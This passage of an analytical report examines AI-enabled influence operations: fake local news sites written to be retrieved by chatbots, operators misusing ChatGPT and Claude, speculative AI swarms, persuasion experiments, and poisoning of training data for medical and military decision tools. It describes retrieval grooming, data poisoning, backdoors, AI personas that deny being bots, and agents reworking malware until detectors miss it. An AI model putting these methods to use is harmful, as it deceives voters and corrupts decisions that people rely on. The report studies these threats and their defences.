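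Brandt writes that Storm-1516 may have benefited from chatbots without targeting them, much as Kremlin outlets benefited in the 2010s when search engines had little else to show on a topic. A defender looking for signs of grooming, such as bulk publication or pages formatted for crawlers, would have found nothing suspicious in one post on X. As with the Pravda story about the effigy, the speed shows that the tools found the claim through live search and had not learned it in training.

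### Local news written for crawlers

The fake newspapers left many more signs of an attempt to influence AI. Johnson (2026), in *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot*, reported that VisionHeight, an Israeli security company, had found 37 websites in six states, with names such as "Wolverine State Report" and "Peach State Bulletin". Nitsan Daniel, its co-founder, told Johnson that the company had since traced the operation to at least 14 states and 460 pages. A typical state had five or six sites that cited one another, some posing as news outlets and others as opinion pages.

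These pages repeated statements of the form "Candidate X is the stronger choice" hundreds of times, changing the wording slightly for housing, taxes and other issues, which would make them tedious for most people to read. But a page that contains almost the same words as a voter's question has a good chance of turning up in a chatbot's search. The operators had also set the sites to admit the crawlers of major US AI companies, but the repetition is better evidence that they intended to reach chatbots.

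VisionHeight measured the pages' content more thoroughly than their effects. Most of its work concerned AI answers in Google search, but Daniel also confirmed that Perplexity, an AI search tool, had cited the "Tarheel State Report" as its first source for an answer. VisionHeight sells threat intelligence and so has an interest in finding threats, so it helps that a news organisation then ran its own test.

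In late October NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive US House races. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports, for example, that when asked which candidates in Michigan's 4th district care about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, said he had the most detailed published plan, and linked to the "Kalamazoo Beacon". All 16 stories the Beacon had published were about McCann. It was one of ten supposed news sites, all on VisionHeight's list of 37, that each promoted a single Democrat.

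ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of those NPR collected, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), a summary of the report. That implies a sample of only about 40 responses. The Michigan question also closely matches what the sites were offering, so the figure is weak evidence of how ChatGPT answers election questions in general. Huo reported that Google's products avoided promoting the sites.

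Nobody has established who was responsible. VisionHeight named no one, and NPR could not reach the operators. The House Democrats' campaign committee denied involvement, and JoAnna Mendoza, an Arizona candidate whom the sites promoted, said she did not know who ran them. The network may be entirely domestic, in which case it would fall outside the European definition of FIMI. It may also contain few false statements, since McCann could well have published a detailed plan, but it was deceptive about who was speaking. Renée DiResta, who studies online influence at Georgetown University, told NPR that campaigns can reasonably write material for chatbots to find, but that posing as a news outlet is deceptive.

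### Fake newspapers for human readers

American political groups have been imitating local papers for years. The Tow Center's *“Pink Slime” Partisan journalism and the future of local news* found both progressive and conservative funders behind imitation local news sites, though most of the sites belonged to Metric Media, a network with ties to conservative and pro-business groups. Metric Media had more than 1,100 sites, about 30 times as many as VisionHeight first counted. In Illinois, NPR (2022) examined printed papers from a network that Dan Proft, a conservative talk show host, ran to help Republicans. The papers carried no clear statement of their purpose.

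On the Democratic side, Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) counted at least 51 sites with names like the "Milwaukee Metro Times". The sites surrounded slanted political stories with local news and short items about sports teams and attractions, because the operators needed to convince human visitors that they were reading a newspaper. The Kalamazoo Beacon did without this padding, which presumably made it cheaper to produce.

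Even the older sites did not always depend on readers, because campaigns quoted them in advertisements to make attacks look like reporting, as Axios' *National Democrats mimic news sites to influence voters in Colorado* (2022) describes. The Columbia Journalism Review's *One super PAC's curious reliance on a short-lived, lavishly funded quasi-news site* reports an analysis of 92 mailers from a Democratic group's Michigan page, which found 69 citations of one short-lived site, the "Main Street Sentinel". The same magazine described the "Morning Mirror", a supposed local news aggregator that seemed to have no social media audience.

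So people were creating fake papers to be cited before anyone wrote them for chatbots. The difference is that a chatbot now does the citing. Voters can guess that a mailer attacking a candidate came from the candidate's opponents and discount its footnotes, but they have no such reason to suspect an answer from ChatGPT, because OpenAI is not a candidate. The operators get a citation from an apparently neutral party without having to persuade an editor or pay for postage.

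Chatbots repeated false stories from fake local newspapers before 2026. In June 2024, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots with 57 prompts about false stories linked to John Mark Dougan, the American propagandist in Moscow. The chatbots repeated the stories 32 percent of the time, often citing his fake local news sites as reliable, according to Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024). The 2026 network looks like a change in degree, because its creators wrote pages to exploit a weakness that was already public.

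### The first day of a story

The Talarico claim exploited the most difficult kind of data void, one that opens as the news breaks. On 21 October Lead Stories searched Google News and Yahoo News for reports of the accusation from established outlets and found none. Editors have good reasons not to publish an unsupported allegation of child abuse two weeks before an election, but while they don't cover it, search results contain little about the accusation besides the fake.

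Chatbots did much better on topics with more coverage. Russia shelled the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra monastery in June 2026, and pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that when NPR and NewsGuard later asked six chatbots why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six identified the claim as false. By contrast, the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately tested chatbots on topics without mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large gave 128 answers each, and about 70 percent of each model's answers repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites. The test was a worst case by design, but a fabricated scandal has almost as little mainstream coverage on its first day.

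The index suggests a regularly updated list of hostile sites for models to exclude. Such a list would help against an established network such as Pravda, but it would not have covered an X account impersonating a private citizen or a newspaper that nobody had heard of.

In September, Google and Microsoft both announced safeguards for the midterms, about a month before their tools repeated the Talarico claim. Microsoft acknowledged then that election information "changes quickly and can be incomplete, contested, or stripped of essential context". Brandt wants AI companies to make chatbots warn users when information is scarce or thinly sourced, especially close to an election. Many search engines already show such warnings. Developers can adapt this old defence, and it does not depend on checking whether a claim is true. The warnings would be less effective against the fake local papers, which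 cited one another to make their claims look widely sourced.

### Views, answers and votes

Reporters have mostly described voters' use of chatbots rather than measured it. Huo writes that "some voters" were turning to ChatGPT for help in choosing candidates, and Johnson that many people consult chatbots about politics. Neither description is precise enough to estimate how many people saw the false answer about Talarico or the link to the Kalamazoo Beacon. Google's AI Overview probably has the largest audience, because it reaches people who never decided to use a chatbot. Many of them will have gone no further than the summary, since 60 percent of searches end without a click, according to the Global Disinformation Index.

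Neither episode shows an effect on votes. The 850,000 views of the Talarico video include views by people outside Texas and by people who recognised it as fake, and nobody has reported how many Texans believed it. Researchers cannot infer an effect from the election result, because too many other things influenced it. They would have to compare voters who received the chatbots' answers with similar voters who did not. Experiments on chatbot persuasion make that kind of comparison, but they mostly test conversations in which the chatbot argues a case, not short replies to factual questions.

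Lead Stories and NewsGuard debunked the video the day after it appeared, and X removed the original post, but copies were still online a week later, some with hundreds of shares. Although a chatbot could change its answer as soon as a search found the fact-checks, Texans who had already voted early could not change their ballots.

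## Covert influence operations run with AI

Outsiders who study a fake video or newspaper can only guess from the finished product how much of the work AI did, but AI companies can also read what the operators typed. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, a report of 8 October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT while getting stories into real news outlets. OpenAI rated their impact 5 and 4 out of 6, while few of its earlier cases had scored above 2, as Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*. AI saved both groups a good deal of writing, but they still relied on employees and editors who did not know whom they were helping.

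### A fake think tank with real employees

The Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, which supposedly studied the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They invented its leader, Mia Clark, and OpenAI named the operation "Dark Clark" after her. Their main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, but they also tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

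According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. Some covered wage scales and hiring and firing decisions, so OpenAI concluded that the Russians probably controlled the centre rather than just observing or working for it.

The operators also used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for fake audio recordings. They spread one clip in which the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. In May, during protests against the Bolivian government, they released another in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it.

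Most of the centre's publications, however, were original research by people it had hired in Latin America. OpenAI believes they worked in good faith and did not know their employer was Russian. Russian operatives had deceived freelance journalists in much the same way in 2020, before ChatGPT existed.

OpenAI did not attribute the operation to a particular agency, but it found that the operators asked about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organisation. Politology reportedly took over the influence work of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late Wagner leader whose companies had funded the Internet Research Agency.

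### Journalists who did not exist

In the Iranian operation, which OpenAI called "Bogus Bylines", the operators posed as seven invented journalists and offered editors articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. They used ChatGPT to polish long articles, write pitches to editors and draft internal reports. They also used it to write batches of social media comments in English and Persian.

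OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the seven names, which about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets had published or republished between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but a follower count is a poor measure of how many people read the articles, and many of the articles attracted few comments. The operators' own social media comments also attracted little engagement.

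The impact ratings measure how far material spreads beyond an operation's own accounts, not whether anyone believed it. In the Russian case, OpenAI relied partly on fact-checks and official denials, which show that somebody thought the claims worth answering. The operators also boasted of successes in their internal reports, including a response from a member of the European Parliament. Because operators have an interest in impressing their superiors, OpenAI investigated the impact itself. It found that campaigns to place stories in established media seemed to reach more people than campaigns built on fake accounts.

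OpenAI was most struck by how these operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". The KGB also wanted its AIDS story to appear first in a newspaper with no obvious link to Moscow. OpenAI banned the accounts but did not name the outlets that carried the Iranian articles, so readers of those outlets cannot tell which articles to distrust.

A case from August 2026 involved even less AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed the promoters of the International Burke Institute, which called itself an "expert community" based in Israel. Its website attributed academic papers to the wrong authors and carried an index of national sovereignty that made Russia look good. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, the site also listed at least three of the Council's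 current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute.

The operators used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts that sent people to the website, not to write the site itself, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it took down a malicious Russian plan to spread misinformation* reports that the site called Germany's "traffic light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light. This older kind of mistake helped give the operators away. Some of the operation's Telegram channels had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers, and OpenAI judged the impact to be fairly limited.

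### More articles from the same staff

The best measurement of what AI adds to a propagandist's output comes from a study of DCWeekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. The BBC and Darren Linvill's team at Clemson University exposed the site as part of a Russian-backed network in December 2023. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared what the site published before and after its operators adopted AI. Linvill also worked on that study and later helped trace the Talarico video.

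Researchers examined nearly 23,000 articles and found that a Russian propaganda site doubled its output and covered a wider range of topics after it began using AI, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. The articles made with AI were about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones.

A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out that something else changed at the same time, such as the site's budget. The study also covers only one site, which used AI from 2023. Doubling a website's output is a real gain, but propagandists who only want volume hardly need a language model, since the Pravda network published 6.3 million articles in 2025 by copying other people's work.

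AI is more useful for tailoring a story to different readers. Anthropic's September 2026 report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* describes a French advertising agency, LKM Company, that used Anthropic's model Claude to supply about 70 fake news websites. The network rewrote real news stories with a political slant, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. One Claude account produced at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, which would take a large staff of translators and editors without AI.

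Yet most of the articles that Anthropic identified got little response. Anthropic rated the network 2 on the same impact scale because it found no sign that the material had spread beyond the network's own websites and accounts. The operators did not hide their coordination well either. On 11 September 2025, their sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another.

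There is little direct evidence on cost. In February 2026 OpenAI banned accounts linked to Rybar, a pro-Kremlin outlet that had used ChatGPT as a "content farm" and to plan operations in Africa (The Record, *Russian propaganda network uses ChatGPT to plan influence operations in Africa*). The most ambitious plan had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year, according to UNITED24 Media. That is $50,000 a month, or 4 percent of what the Internet Research Agency spent in 2016. The comparison is imperfect because Rybar's plan was only a proposal, while the Internet Research Agency was a large organisation already at work. Still, the planners already had ChatGPT and expected to need a substantial budget.

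### Software that decides when to post

Ordinary bots follow simple rules, such as replying to every post that contains a certain hashtag. In 2025 Anthropic described a service for hire that instead used its language model, Claude, to decide whether each fake account should like, share, comment on or ignore a particular post.

The service ran more than 100 political personas and kept a structured record of each one's activity and changing political views, according to Software Plaza's *Claude AI exploited in global influence campaign using 100+ fake political personas*. These records let a persona stay consistent for months and across languages. When people accused an account of being a bot, it often answered with humour or sarcasm. Anthropic's researchers thought this patient approach was harder to detect than trying to go viral, and possibly more effective.

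This is the clearest known example of AI taking over a step that had needed a person's judgment. The Internet Research Agency paid staff to read posts and decide how to respond. But Claude's decisions were about tactics. People had designed the service, which ran at least four separate campaigns, presumably for different clients who each set their own goals.

Anthropic's 2026 report describes another commercial platform, which an Istanbul company sold for use in Malaysian elections. It managed about a thousand fake accounts on X, gave each a period of normal-looking activity before using it, and let the customer choose how many artificial views to add to a politician's posts. One request was for a million views for the prime minister. The company used Claude to build much of the platform, but software that inflates view counts is not new. Anthropic could not verify the results, which came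 from the company's own dashboards, and found no evidence that the campaign had reached real communities.

Hackers have delegated more to AI than propagandists have. The same report describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware, then rebuilt the malware until they no longer detected it. People stepped in mostly to adjust the instructions. One likely reason for the difference is that a program can test within minutes whether an antivirus product recognises a file, but has no comparable test for whether a post has changed somebody's mind.

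### AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, predict that influence operations will go much further. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents with five features:

- The agents keep lasting identities and memories.
- They pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content.
- They adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond.
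- They need little human oversight.
- They can work across several platforms.

An ordinary botnet spreads a message by repeating it on a schedule. An AI swarm could instead enter many communities, argue for the same conclusion in each one's own language, test millions of small variations and copy the ones that worked. Readers would see what looked like independent people agreeing. Schroeder and colleagues worry more about this apparent agreement than about any single false claim, because people are influenced by what others seem to think. A crowd's combined judgment is also reliable only when its members form their views separately.

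Such a swarm could meet the test for being new in kind, because current detection methods look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. Agents that post at irregular hours in different styles would not show that pattern. Schroeder and colleagues call for detectors trained on simulated swarms and for stronger proof that an account belongs to a person. They acknowledge that identity checks could endanger dissidents who need anonymity.

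Parts of this already exist. The 2025 service had lasting personas with memories, and its model made tactical choices. The French network varied its message for different audiences. Nobody has publicly documented an operation in which a large group of agents learned from people's reactions and revised its own strategy with little supervision. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026), a study of the danger in Africa, finds that the components are emerging but that nobody has shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use. Schroeder and colleagues say the harms to democracy depend on how platforms, governments and the public respond.

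The public record may lag behind what operators are doing. AI companies can see only what happens on their own models, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found more and more operators using several models. An operator can also run an open model on private machines, where no company sees the prompts. Investigators then lose a valuable source of evidence. For example, a Chinese operation placed Spanish translations of its articles in Latin American outlets and also posted comments on X. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's lead investigator, told reporters that his team could connect the articles to the comments only because it saw how the operators used AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025).

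### Debate champions against AI

Experiments have shown that AI is persuasive, at least in text conversations, so if AI campaigns usually reach few people, a lack of persuasiveness is unlikely to be the reason. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 participants held 18,978 conversations.

In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with either a person or an AI model, which argued for the proposal, and rated it again. The discussion typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, and the effects below are relative to that group.

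| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Those who returned for coaching could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. None of the people tested did reliably better than the AI's average.

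The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by just under 7.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and only tied with the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also largely unable to tell when claims were false, which would help anyone using AI to spread propaganda.

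A fake account cannot send 300 words within a second and still pass for a person, so a covert operation has to give up the speed behind AI's advantage. An operator could still have something as persuasive as a coached debater behind every account. Holding 14-minute conversations with a million people would take human persuaders about 233,000 hours, or roughly 130 years of full-time work for one person.

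### How long the effect lasts

Most of the effect in these experiments faded. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received a second bonus, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

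Repeated conversations might sustain or increase the effect, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave that question to future work. A covert persuader would probably also have a harder task than the AI in their experiments, which could argue at length. The covert persuader would have to wait for a suitable moment and say little enough to avoid suspicion.

Whoever controlled a popular chatbot would find many such moments, and even a small shift across millions of users could be important. The operators in OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports did not control one and instead worked through fake accounts, websites, front organisations and, in some cases, state media.

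### The problem of reaching people

A campaign's effect on public opinion depends on how many people it reaches and how far it moves each of them. If one voter in a thousand had a conversation with an AI that shifted their opinion by 13 points, the average across the electorate would move by 0.013 points. Doubling the AI's persuasiveness would raise that to 0.026. Reaching a hundred times as many people would raise it to 1.3, but fake accounts with few followers cannot easily reach that many.

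Experimenters pay participants to read and reply, but outside an experiment, people scroll past most posts and rarely discuss policy with a stranger for a quarter of an hour. Schroeder and colleagues note that one percent of Twitter users saw 70 percent of the Internet Research Agency's posts in 2016, and that researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. When OpenAI first removed influence operations in May 2024, Nimmo already said that AI did not solve the problem of distribution, according to Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations* (2024).

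Two years later the pattern had largely held. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no meaningful spread from a Chinese campaign against American data centres, although the campaign had tried to exploit real local worries about electricity prices. Most of the influence material in Anthropic's September report also drew little or no genuine response, in some cases because Anthropic shut the operation down before the material could reach people.

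Direct messaging could narrow the gap between the laboratory and the field. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. A campaign that has people's phone numbers can message them without first building a following, though they can still ignore it.

Anthropic found that influence operations had the widest genuine reach when state media, which already have an audience, distributed their material. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator whom Anthropic links to Politology used Claude to write scripts and posts for Radio Lengo Songo, a station the Wagner Group set up in 2017. The operator also used Claude to write employment contracts and to score employees' articles when deciding whom to dismiss. Anthropic rated the operation 4 out of 6 because the station broadcast the material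 every day and local news outlets carried it. Anthropic closed the operator's account but had no control over the station.

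## Corrupted AI advice in medical, intelligence and military decisions

An influence campaign achieves little if hardly anyone reads its material. Hershkovitz argues that data poisoning avoids this problem because it works through AI systems that summarise and recommend, so it doesn't have to persuade anyone directly. Defences against propaganda, such as labelling sources or teaching people to be sceptical, mostly depend on somebody seeing the message. If Hershkovitz is right, these defences would fail against data poisoning, and it would be a new kind of danger.

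### Three layers and four cases

Hershkovitz pictures an AI system as a three-storey building. The bottom floor is the data that developers collect or the system looks up. The middle floor is the algorithm, which turns data into learned behaviour, and the top floor is the application, where people use the output. Poison can enter on a lower floor and show its effects only at the top. A false report about an army's strength might enter a dataset, shape what a model learns, and reappear months later as one line in a briefing. The engineer who cleaned the dataset and the officer who reads the briefing never see each other's material.

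He concedes that people were contaminating shared information long before language models existed. Partisans rewrote Wikipedia articles, and spammers built networks of links to fool search engines. Many of the defences are also old, including checking sources and reviewing edit histories. In his view, the new development is that contamination now reaches decision-makers through systems they trust to do part of their thinking.

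Israel's National Cyber Directorate and the defence ministry's research directorate support the project behind his memorandum. Both have an interest in the threat being taken seriously, which is a reason to look closely at his evidence.

He offers four main cases. In 2016, Twitter users got Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to post racist abuse and Holocaust denial within 16 hours of its launch. The Pravda network is also a real operation, but its known effects are on Wikipedia and public chatbots. The other two cases are researchers' demonstrations: Carlini and colleagues' attacks on Wikipedia snapshots and image collections, and a 2018 experiment on drug doses. None of the four involved a system that a doctor, analyst or commander was using. There is no publicly documented case in which an attacker changed a real medical, intelligence or military decision by poisoning a decision-support system.

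Hershkovitz writes in the summary that data poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but a later chapter describes attacks on language models already in use as "largely theoretical". Beykou, writing for RUSI, calls supply-chain compromise only a "plausible route" to disruption and espionage once defence and decision-making depend on AI. Hershkovitz also writes that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot gave no warnings when asked about Pravda's material, but NewsGuard's first audit found that they often debunked its claims.

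An attack could have happened without becoming public, because governments keep such failures secret and, as Hershkovitz points out, a poisoned forecasting model may look like one that has gone out of date. But the same could be said of any system in which nobody has found a problem, so it is not evidence of an attack.

### Fake patients and a blood thinner

An older experiment on drug doses clearly shows how poisoned training data can corrupt medical advice. Warfarin prevents blood clots, but too much can cause fatal bleeding and too little lets clots form. The right dose depends on a patient's genes, other medicines and many other factors. In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski and colleagues trained models to predict the dose from patient records, then added fake patients to the training data.

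The models were linear regressions, which are far simpler than language models:

dose = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆₇x₁₆₇

Each x is a fact about the patient, such as whether they carry a certain gene variant. Training chooses the weights (the w's) and the constant b that minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual doses. Squaring gives large differences extra influence, so a few misleading records can pull the whole formula towards them. The attack program repeatedly adjusted the fake patients' characteristics and doses in whatever direction increased the model's errors.

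Adding one fake patient for every five real ones, a poisoning rate of 20 percent, changed the predicted dose by at least 139 percent for half of the patients and by at least 359 percent for one in ten. The median dose was 30 milligrams a week, and a 139 percent increase would raise it to about 72. At a poisoning rate of 8 percent, half of the doses still changed by at least 75 percent.

Hershkovitz cites the experiment as proof that "small, targeted changes" can mislead clinical models, but 20 percent of the training data is not small, and the 250-document backdoor needed only a tiny fraction of that share. Still, the researchers trained on a third of each 1,400-record sample, which implies a modest number of fake patients, about 93.

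Jagielski and colleagues also developed an effective defence called TRIM. It trains a model, keeps the records that the model fits best, trains again on those alone, and repeats until the selection stops changing. The defender has to estimate how many records are genuine. In tests, TRIM kept the model's error within 1 percent of that of a model trained on clean data. The researchers also proved that, at least for the simplest type of regression, if TRIM finds the best possible selection, the error on most of the genuine records is no more than 1 + α/(1 − α) times the clean model's error, where α is the poisoning rate. At a poisoning rate of 20 percent, the limit is 1.25 times the clean model's error.

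In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller and colleagues (2020) revisited warfarin dosing with only 2 percent fake samples. Poisoning still led to unacceptable doses for more patients, but an improved version of the TRIM defense considerably reduced their number.

TRIM, which repeatedly refits a model to find data points that fit badly, took about 0.02 seconds on the warfarin data. Doing the same with a large language model's training documents would be impractical because the model would have to be retrained each time, and a well-written falsehood might fit well anyway.

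No patient took any of these doses. Doctors check warfarin patients with regular blood tests, and most would question a dose that had more than doubled. They would be more likely to miss a smaller error. The harm a poisoned model can do therefore depends on how often people catch its bad advice.

### Doctors who trusted wrong advice

Doctors often fail to catch corrupted AI advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

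Like a dormant backdoor, the supposed product worked well until the experimenters wanted it to fail. Users would probably stop trusting a real product that was wrong 30 percent of the time, but an attacker would not need it to fail that often.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested a working AI tool that cites its sources. They asked 46 dermatology doctors to answer medical questions, then showed them the tool's answers and let them change their own. The doctors' overall accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

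When the tool was wrong and the doctor was right, doctors gave up their correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they judged that a source cited by the tool supported its answer, but in only 2 of the 25 where they judged that none did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random. Some questions may have been confusing enough both to produce a plausible citation and to leave the doctor unsure.

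The tool's mistakes were ordinary errors that nobody had planted. The result still matters for poisoning because careful people are supposed to check citations, and an attacker who gets a false article into a system's search results supplies both the wrong answer and a source that supports it.

Showing how an AI reached its answer may not stop bad advice from misleading people. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that people defer to the machine more readily when its answers are harder to check. It also describes a simulation in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong advice than with no advice.

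### Friend or enemy aircraft

Soldiers might defer even more, since they work under time pressure. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants could then change their answer after seeing a recommendation, sometimes wrong, that was labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst.

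People with the least background in AI changed their answer 20 percent of the time after receiving AI advice, compared with 25 percent of the time for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. A moderate background seems to make people more trusting of AI than little or no background. But these figures include people who switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance on AI rather than how often its advice misled people.

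Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier rounds, where participants could see the right answer for themselves, the cadets had an estimated 8.3 percent chance of switching to the AI's wrong answer, versus 18.2 percent for the civilians.

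The researchers think the cadets' training may explain the gap, but they did not test this. The cadets were also better at the task, which the estimates account for, and they took part in 2025, three years after the civilians.

Both rates may also be too low, because they may include people who had already made the AI's mistake and so could not be misled into it. AI advice appeared in four of the nine experimental conditions, so 702 people playing five easier rounds would produce about 1,560 trials with advice. This is close to the 1,592 that the researchers count, which suggests that they included trials in which the person already agreed with the AI. Including these trials probably also inflates their finding that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, since people who were already right had nothing to change.

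Radiologists were misled much more often than either group. One likely reason is that the aircraft task came with a simple guide to wing and tail shapes, whereas reading a mammogram takes years of training and still leaves room for doubt. Another is that the radiologists had just watched the supposed AI get ten cases right. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people make more of these errors with machines that are consistently accurate. This helps an attacker whose poisoning leaves a system reliable almost all of the time.

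Real accidents have involved both errors by automated systems and people disregarding correct output. In 2003, errors in the Patriot missile system's automated identification contributed to two incidents that killed three people, according to Horowitz and Kahn. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew disregarded a computer system that had, by Kahn and colleagues' account, identified the aircraft correctly. None of the experiments tested serving officers or intelligence analysts, and none used a system that had actually been poisoned.

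### AI in the US military

The Pentagon offers its staff commercial language models through its GenAI.mil portal, which had more than 2 million users in one week of September 2026 (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini there on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon approved ChatGPT for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

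Unclassified work can still matter. Officials have used the portal to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). A legislator who reads such a report is several steps away from whatever the model retrieved or learned, as in the situation Hershkovitz describes. AI has also moved closer to operations. During the 2026 war with Iran, technical experts built dozens of trial apps alongside staff at the command that moves American troops and supplies (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*).

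The US military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System for targeting. The software combines intelligence and other data for commanders. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said that Maven had helped strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran war. That averages 342 a day, or about one every four minutes. Many people work on targets at once, so the average does not show how long anyone spent checking each target.

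Kahn and colleagues describe Maven as using computer vision, machine learning and data integration, so these figures are not evidence that a language model was choosing targets. They also report that 20 people using Maven in an American army corps matched the performance of a targeting operation in the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 people.

Ukraine uses similar software to combine battlefield data, and Israel has used a system called Lavender to search for suspected combatants in Gaza. According to early reports, Israeli operators had only seconds to approve a strike. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the results reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders would accept. If so, a commander's rules can matter as much as an operator's automation bias.

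Intelligence agencies disclose less about their use of AI. Hershkovitz writes that they often fine-tune public models for classified work, which would expose that work to a poisoned model, but he names no agency that does this.

### Stuxnet and Curveball

Attackers deceived people through trusted instruments before anyone used AI to do so. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. While it interfered with the machines, it replayed recordings of normal readings to the control room. The operators already trusted their screens, so the attackers didn't have to persuade them.

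Stuxnet's makers needed detailed knowledge of one plant and a way into a network that was not connected to the internet. Somebody who poisons public data needs neither, but has far less control over the effects. The Iranians could also compare their screens with the centrifuges, which were visibly breaking, while analysts assessing another government's intentions have no such physical check.

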